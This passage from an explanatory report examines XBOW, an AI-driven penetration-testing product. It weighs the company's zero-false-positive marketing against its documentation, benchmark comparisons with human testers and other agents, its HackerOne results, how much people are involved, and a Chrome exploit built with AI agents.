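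By August 2025 XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities. Of these, 22 had received CVE identifiers, and Dolan-Gavitt listed another 154 as pending. That makes 176, so either one of the figures is slightly off or some reports received more than one identifier. XBOW had still to report about 650 other issues. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest step to automate was finding the software's maintainers. XBOW also reported that the demonstration application for MapProxy, a program for serving maps, let attackers read files, but MapProxy's maintainers had not responded 90 days later.

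Reflected cross-site scripting made up 46 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities, or about 80. In this type of attack, the script is in a link that the attacker has to persuade someone to open. Weaknesses that let an attacker run commands on the server, which are usually far more serious, made up 6.3 per cent, or about 11. Only one report was for SQL injection.

The campaign is good evidence that automated validation can support a very large search. It is weaker evidence for the "zero false positives" in the talk's title, because only about one report in eight had an identifier by then, and a canary can't rule out that an application was meant to allow the access.

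### When access may be intended

Dolan-Gavitt gave the example of home storage devices whose web applications deliberately let users read every file on the device. If an agent retrieves a canary from the disk, the validator correctly confirms that it read the file, but the agent has only used a feature of the device.

The same difficulty affects business-logic flaws, which are weaknesses in what an application allows. A common type is the insecure direct object reference, or IDOR, in which a user reaches someone else's data by changing an identifier in a request, such as the number at the end of one of the clinic's web addresses. But if two owners share a pet, the clinic may intend both to see the pet's record.

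A customer can remove some of this ambiguity by planting a secret string, called a canary. The clinic could put one in another owner's private notes and tell XBOW that its test account should never see it. XBOW researchers planted canaries by hand in Redmine, a project management system, and an agent found a way around Redmine's access controls. Dolan-Gavitt's rule of thumb is that the method suits weaknesses that reveal confidential information. If a flaw instead lets one owner cancel another's appointment, there may be no canary to retrieve.

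XBOW uses AI agents to validate IDORs when there is no canary. Muñoz (2026), in *Getting to "Should I?", Instead of "Can I?"*, writes that no deterministic check can validate these cases, because the same response may be correct in one application and a serious vulnerability in another. XBOW's first validator listed arguments for and against each claim, then decided whether the finding was real. Muñoz says this worked better than expected, but the validator had no information about how the application was supposed to behave.

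XBOW added agents that log in under different roles, such as administrator and ordinary user, browse normally, and record what each role can and can't do. When a solver later reports an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), the validator checks whether the access matches what these agents recorded or crosses a boundary between roles.

Muñoz reports that false positives fell significantly, but gives no figures. The method also depends on normal browsing revealing the intended rules. If the clinic's site shows every family's records to everyone, an observing agent could record the mistake as normal behaviour. An agent could also treat legitimate access as a flaw because its test account lacked the relevant permission.

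### The claim of no false positives

XBOW plays down these differences in its marketing. It titled a white paper *Autonomous Pentesting at Machine Speed, Without False Positives*, and it promises on its home page that findings "in generally available classes are confirmed by a deterministic check". It makes the same promise on its product page, and adds on both pages that it labels findings from preview classes.

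XBOW runs generally available attack methods by default in a comprehensive assessment. Customers have to switch on methods in public preview, and XBOW has to give them access to those in private preview. According to XBOW's *Recent Console changes*, customers used to select individual kinds of vulnerability, but now choose only which preview stages to add. Custom canaries are also optional, because the customer has to plant them.

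XBOW's *Vulnerability classification* contradicts the marketing. It lists 63 classes of weakness from a public catalogue, 9 of which are informational, meaning that XBOW reports them without trying to exploit them. In December 2026, XBOW confirmed the other 54 as follows:

| Who or what confirms the finding | Generally available | Public preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program code | 15 | 0 |
| AI agents | 35 | 4 |

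AI agents confirm findings in 70 per cent of the generally available vulnerability classes that XBOW exploits. These classes include default passwords, weak encryption, incorrect authorisation and business-logic errors. The documentation says that "some false positives are possible" in them. Program code confirms SQL injection, cross-site scripting, server-side request forgery and most of the other attacks that Dolan-Gavitt discussed.

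The rest of the documentation is inconsistent. In its guide to interpreting results, XBOW says all validated findings have "no false positives", but in its introduction for security experts it requires only that generally available methods have low rates of false positives and false negatives. In its canary instructions, XBOW says canaries are the only way to prove business-logic flaws, yet it uses AI agents to confirm findings in its generally available class for business-logic errors.

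There are also doubts about the 15 deterministic classes, for which XBOW's table promises no false positives. Another XBOW guide recommends canaries for SQL injection, file reading and running commands because they "reduce false positive results". Dolan-Gavitt said that checks for these attacks had somewhat higher false-positive rates without a canary.

XBOW has not explained the conflict between its marketing and its table. Ciccone wrote in June 2026 that most of XBOW's checks are deterministic, but that validators for complex business-logic flaws compare a finding with a threat model that XBOW generates. A threat model describes what could go wrong in the application. Most checks could be deterministic if most findings come from a few common classes, such as cross-site scripting. The home page would still be incorrect, because its claim covers every generally available class.

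The marketing may also describe an earlier version of the product. XBOW's older *Attack types* page lists seven default attacks, and Dolan-Gavitt described deterministic checks for all seven, so the home page's promise would have fitted those attacks well. But even then, a full assessment also looked for problems such as default passwords and exposed information, and XBOW acknowledged in June 2025 that some validators used a language model.

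*XBOW Features in 2026* (Sood, 2026), an article for the competing company CodeAnt AI, gives more precise figures and attributes them to XBOW's documentation. In XBOW's internal tests, more than 90 per cent of findings from generally available methods were real, as were more than 70 per cent of those from methods in public preview. XBOW's security team reviews findings from methods in private preview before customers see them. A generally available method that only just exceeded 90 per cent would be respectable for a security tool, but almost ten in every hundred of its findings would be false.

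The one outside measurement comes from the security consultancy Doyensec, which compared XBOW with its competitor Aikido and checked every finding by hand. Aikido commissioned the work, and Carettoni (2026) announced it in May 2026 in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*. In *Aikido vs XBOW*, Aikido's account of the results, Frelas reports that XBOW found 31 real vulnerabilities across two applications and had a false-positive rate of 3 per cent, which corresponds to one false finding in 32. Aikido's own rate was 4 per cent. Aikido had little reason to understate XBOW's errors, so the low rate is credible. But with only 32 findings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 16 per cent.

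The rate may also reflect human review. XBOW says on its home page that findings "are reviewed before you see them", and Sood reports that, in its Amazon cloud marketplace listing, the company promises a final review by a human security expert. If XBOW's staff removed false findings before Doyensec received the reports, the validators let through more errors than the comparison shows.

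## How XBOW differs from scanners and from human testers

XBOW runs automatically, as a scanner does, but it chooses its attacks by reading the application's replies, as a human tester does.

| | Scanner | XBOW | Human-led test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | Works through preset probes | A language model reads each reply and picks an action | A person reads each reply and picks an action |
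| Proving a finding | Usually matches a pattern in the reply | Exploits the weakness, then checks the result with program code or another AI agent | The tester exploits the weakness and judges the result |
| Business logic | Mostly misses it | Infers the rules from what different test accounts can do | Can ask the owner what the rules are |
| How often it can run | At any time | At any time, at a noticeable cost in computing | Usually once or twice a year |

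XBOW can change course because of its design. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) says that conventional automated tools still struggle with multi-step workflows, application-specific rules and attacks that combine several weaknesses.

XBOW's design also means that it proves a vulnerability by exploiting it, but doing so doesn't require AI. The conventional program sqlmap exploits SQL injection automatically. Dhakal and colleagues rate it as strong on that weakness but too specialised to cover the rest of a web application, so XBOW's advantage here is that it covers more kinds of weakness.

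Human testers still have an advantage in finding business-logic flaws. In CyberScoop's summer 2025 article *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins described such a flaw as a loophole in a workflow. He said an AI has difficulty finding one because it needs to understand what the application is for and the business around it. XBOW has since added agents that learn what each kind of user can do, but a human tester can ask a client, such as a veterinary clinic, whether two owners may share a pet's record.

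XBOW can run far more often than human testers can, and the company advertises first findings within hours and free retests of fixes. Cost still limits how often a customer can use it. De Moor told CyberScoop that the system was "quite compute intensive and not cheap" and had earned less in bounties than it cost to run. At Pentest On-Demand's entry price of $4,000, weekly tests would cost the clinic $208,000 a year, about as much as a dozen human tests at de Moor's figure of $18,000 each. A customer that tests constantly would presumably negotiate a lower price.

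On its home page, XBOW claims to build attacks that scanners and one-off tests "never reach". Its design doesn't guarantee this, since human testers also combine weaknesses. Only a comparison on the same targets could show whether the claim is true, and XBOW has published one such comparison with human testers.

### The 2024 experiment

*XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (De Moor, 2024) compares the system with five professional testers on the 104 applications XBOW had commissioned. The testers were one principal, one staff, two senior and one junior, and each had 40 hours to capture as many flags as possible.

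The principal tester, Federico Muttis, had more than 20 years' experience. He and XBOW each solved 88 applications (85 per cent), while the staff tester solved 59 per cent. Between them, the five human testers solved 91 (87.5 per cent). XBOW finished in 28 minutes.

That was a remarkable result for 2024, but the "top human pentester" in the title was one man working for one week. XBOW also commissioned the tasks, hired the testers and reported the scores. De Moor noted that the setting was controlled.

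The tasks left out much of what makes a penetration test difficult. Every application contained a flaw and a flag, so nobody had to decide whether there was anything to find, when to stop looking or whether odd behaviour was a fault. *Boosting offensive security with AI*, an early version of XBOW's website, says the company gave the system each task's description. These descriptions can contain strong hints. One mentions serialised objects inside cookies, which reveals where to look and what to look for. XBOW reported that the system also worked without descriptions but gave no score, and de Moor doesn't say what the human testers knew about each task.

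The difference in time shows how much longer a customer would wait for Muttis than for XBOW, but it doesn't measure the total work or what it cost. If XBOW had attacked the applications one after another, it would have averaged 16 seconds on each, so it almost certainly attacked many at once. Muttis had to take them in turn, averaging 23 minutes on each.

Muttis came first on the hardest tasks and XBOW second. XBOW beat all five people on the easy and medium tasks, which de Moor said resemble most real vulnerabilities. The set has 45 easy, 51 medium and only 8 hard applications, so Muttis's lead on the hard ones may be a single flag. De Moor still expected people to do better on the hard tasks, because those need creativity and an understanding of context.

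### Later scores on the same tasks

Because XBOW released the 104 applications, others have tested their own systems on them. Dhakal and colleagues at Kroda Labs used Codex, OpenAI's general programming tool, without adding any instructions or software for security work. They planted a new random flag in each application and ran the whole set twice with each of three models.

| Model used in Codex | Solved in first run | Solved in second run | Solved in at least one run |
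|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 99 |

By July 2026, an ordinary programming tool costing about $70 a run could beat the 88 that XBOW and Muttis had scored. GPT-5.5 had a larger budget than the older models, but it solved 89 applications for 75 cents or less each.

The study also gives a rough indication of how much specialised software adds to a given model, which XBOW's own tests don't show. MAPTA is a research system with a coordinator, attacking agents and a separate validation step, much like XBOW. It had solved 80 applications with GPT-5, while Codex averaged 70 with the same model. MAPTA also cost less per application, about 21 cents against 27. But two runs of Codex together solved 81, and Dhakal and colleagues took MAPTA's score from its published results rather than running it themselves. Detailed security instructions didn't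 help Codex, whose score fell to 64 and 58 with one set of them.

Results also vary between runs. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 applications in each run, but only 59 were the same. Another programming agent, Pi, fell from 58 to 46. XBOW and Muttis tied in the 2024 experiment, but a repeat could easily have put either one ahead.

The security company LaunchSafe has reported a perfect score. *Mako* (Narisetty and Kore, 2026) describes a system that captured all 104 flags, but the system built or improved about 50 of its tools while working on the same applications, so the score is weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar targets. The paper's table of other systems includes four that scored from 100 to 103. One of these had access to the source code, and the company behind another reported the score itself without supporting data. The table lists XBOW at 85 per cent, but that score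 dates from 2024 and doesn't show how the present product performs.

The set therefore no longer separates the best systems, though it still distinguishes weaker models and tools. Planting random flags doesn't remove the risk that the applications were in the models' training data. Different teams have also had to repair about 40 of the ageing applications before they would run, so their versions of the test may differ slightly.

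XBOW doesn't publish official solutions to the tasks, which limits what new models can learn from them. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) describes a more informative use of the tasks, in which researchers solved 30 of them by hand to see at which step an agent went wrong.

A higher score on these tasks still wouldn't show that a system understands business logic. GPT-5.5 solved all 15 tasks involving IDORs in both runs, but the presence of a flag means the access has already been defined as wrong. On the clinic's real site, the hard part is deciding whether the access is wrong.

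### What happened on HackerOne

HackerOne was a harder test because the owners of real applications judged the reports. In June 2025, XBOW announced that it had submitted nearly 1,060 reports and gave the status of 1,044 of them.

| Status | Reports | What it usually means |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The owner has repaired the weakness |
| Triaged | 303 | The owner has accepted the report but not completed a repair |
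| New | 33 | The owner has yet to look at it |
| Pending | 125 | The owner is still reviewing it |
| Duplicate | 208 | Somebody had already reported the same weakness |
| Informative | 209 | The owner sees no need to act |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report is invalid or doesn't belong in the programme |

The false-positive rate in these figures depends on which reports count as false. Among the 886 reports that owners had decided on, the rate is 4 per cent if only the "not applicable" ones were false, and 28 per cent if all the "informative" ones were too. XBOW says many of the informative reports described real weaknesses that a programme's rules excluded, for example because they were in another company's software. A duplicate may also be a valid finding that someone had already reported.

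XBOW's staff also reviewed the reports before submitting them, so the figures leave out any mistakes the staff caught. De Moor told CyberScoop that the system's false-positive rate was between 0 and 10 per cent, depending on the type of vulnerability.

In the same announcement, XBOW wrote that programme owners had confirmed "every submission" as a real, actionable security issue. This contradicts its own figures, which show that owners hadn't yet decided on 158 reports and had marked 209 as needing no action. XBOW now claims more than 1,500 exploits on HackerOne, but its home page doesn't break them down this way.

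### What the ranking rewards

HackerOne awards reputation points for the number and complexity of the vulnerabilities a participant reports, and gives each vulnerability an impact score from 1 to 50. A participant can rise in the rankings by finding a few serious vulnerabilities or many smaller ones, and Prins placed XBOW in the second group. He told CyberScoop that tools like it "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. CyberScoop gives XBOW's reputation score as about 17, but that figure looks like an average on the impact scale.

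Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, called XBOW's findings "surface material" of the kind that automation finds easily. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, was more generous, saying that the impact of such findings varied widely but that a program could easily test for and confirm them all. That fits the design of XBOW's validators.

XBOW's figures are partial evidence against the criticism. It counted 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low-severity reports over 90 days. A third were high or critical, and only 7 per cent were low. One report concerned a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product, and XBOW said the flaw affected more than 2,000 machines. De Moor denied that the system found only simple weaknesses, and in July 2025 XBOW published accounts of several attacks that were more complicated.

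But these severity ratings show only that XBOW reported many weaknesses rated as serious, not how many of them the owners confirmed. XBOW says the owners assigned the ratings, but there are 885 ratings, and owners had resolved or triaged only 433 reports in total. Even with all 208 duplicates added, more than 200 of the ratings must belong to reports that owners hadn't decided on, had judged to need no action or had not accepted as valid.

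First place also reflects the resources behind the system. XBOW had a staff and venture capital but competed against individuals, and after complaints HackerOne began to rank companies and individuals separately. The ranking shows that XBOW could find valid weaknesses in unfamiliar live applications on a very large scale, but not that it would find more than a good human tester on any one of them.

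### The human role

People were involved before and after each attack, although XBOW described the system on HackerOne as needing "no human input". Programmes publish their rules in ordinary prose, so XBOW used language models and some manual work to work out which targets it was allowed to attack. This occasionally failed, and one programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW.

XBOW's staff also built the software that chose the targets. It scored each site on signs such as login forms, defences and the technology in use, and it grouped near-identical sites by comparing their text and screenshots, so that XBOW didn't waste effort on copies. The company focused on sites likely to repay the cost. A participant's leaderboard rank depends partly on which targets it tests, and people designed XBOW's method for choosing them.

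After an attack, XBOW's security team reviewed the report, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. XBOW says its own team closed most of the 36 reports marked "not applicable". Engineers also stepped in if a task took more than 100 attempts, which de Moor treated as a sign that the system needed adjusting.

"No human input" is therefore accurate only for the attack itself. De Moor was more careful in telling CyberScoop that someone chooses the target and perhaps supplies a login, and the system then works alone until it reports its exploits. On its current home page, XBOW comes closer to that description by claiming only that "no human drives the attack", but it doesn't say who reviews the findings. XBOW's *What Is Autonomous Pentesting?* defines the term as AI doing offensive security work inside a controlled system, and promises to explain what people do at each step.

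The company has also made only modest claims about replacing testers. In the August 2025 post, Waisman called the question of whether XBOW could match humans settled, but wrote that it would take over routine work and leave people free to look for new kinds of vulnerability and "the application-specific bugs that matter most". If so, a customer who replaces human testers entirely with XBOW gives up something important.

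### The Chrome exploit

*Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026), the company's account of the $250,000 Chrome attack, describes people and agents working together from 2 to 7 August 2026. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the browser's source code, tested ideas and developed parts of the attack. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results and decided which parts to combine. The AI cost about $40,000.

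The six days also followed months of preparation. According to The Hacker News, XBOW set itself the challenge in January, and its first complete attack on Chrome took two months. Dolan-Gavitt estimated that, before language models existed, a team of four would have needed six to nine months.

That estimate probably explains why sources disagree on how many people took part. IT之家's *安全团队借助GPT模型攻破Chrome沙箱，获谷歌25万美元赏金* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the number as four, apparently confusing the team in his estimate with the people who did the work. The Hacker News, XBOW's home page and XBOW's press release of 15 October 2026 all give one, and The Hacker News identifies him as Dolan-Gavitt. Google's release notes credit him with two of the three flaws. His own account refers to "XBOW researchers" in the plural, so colleagues may have helped, but the best-supported version is that he alone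 built the winning attack with the agents.

In its press release, XBOW calls the prize the first of its kind for an autonomous security platform, which gives the product too much credit. Chrome is outside the product's scope, and Dolan-Gavitt worked out the cost from Codex logs, so at least some of the agents ran in OpenAI's general-purpose tool. The attack is strong evidence of what an expert can do with a good model and a large budget, but it is no evidence that XBOW can do such work unsupervised.

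### Customers, outside tests and auditors

On its home page, XBOW cites HackerOne and Microsoft as third parties that have scored its record. Microsoft ranks the researchers who report flaws in its products, and XBOW says it was the first autonomous system in that ranking and found three critical Microsoft vulnerabilities on its own. These outside judgements cover individual findings, not what XBOW missed, which a customer would need to know before dropping its human testers.

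A controlled test could measure that, but XBOW cites no test in which an independent body ran the product and human testers on the same application. Doyensec's comparison for Aikido comes closest, but it tested XBOW against Aikido's product, not against human testers.

The customers XBOW quotes praise the system but give few figures. Weimo Liu, the chief executive of PuppyGraph, says a previous testing firm missed important vulnerabilities. Farzan Karimi, deputy head of security at Moderna, says his team uses the proof of each exploit to decide what to repair first. Leo Golovyrin of the Czech company Seznam says that after a year he knows of no comparable product. XBOW selected these statements, and none of the customers says how many vulnerabilities the system found or missed.

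XBOW gives figures for one large, unnamed customer, which tested 180 applications in a month and received 1,216 validated findings, or nearly seven per application. Testing that many applications by hand in a month would be very difficult, so the example supports XBOW's claim about scale. It is weaker evidence of quality, because XBOW doesn't report how serious the findings were, how many the customer accepted or whether people had tested the applications before.

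XBOW markets its reports for use in audits, but it is unclear whether auditors accept them in place of a human-led test. Under "Deployment and compliance", its home page lists several security standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and PCI DSS (for payment cards). The list could refer to XBOW's own compliance or to the audits its customers face. The page doesn't name any auditor that has accepted a report, so a firm buying a test for an audit should first ask its auditor whether XBOW's report would be accepted.
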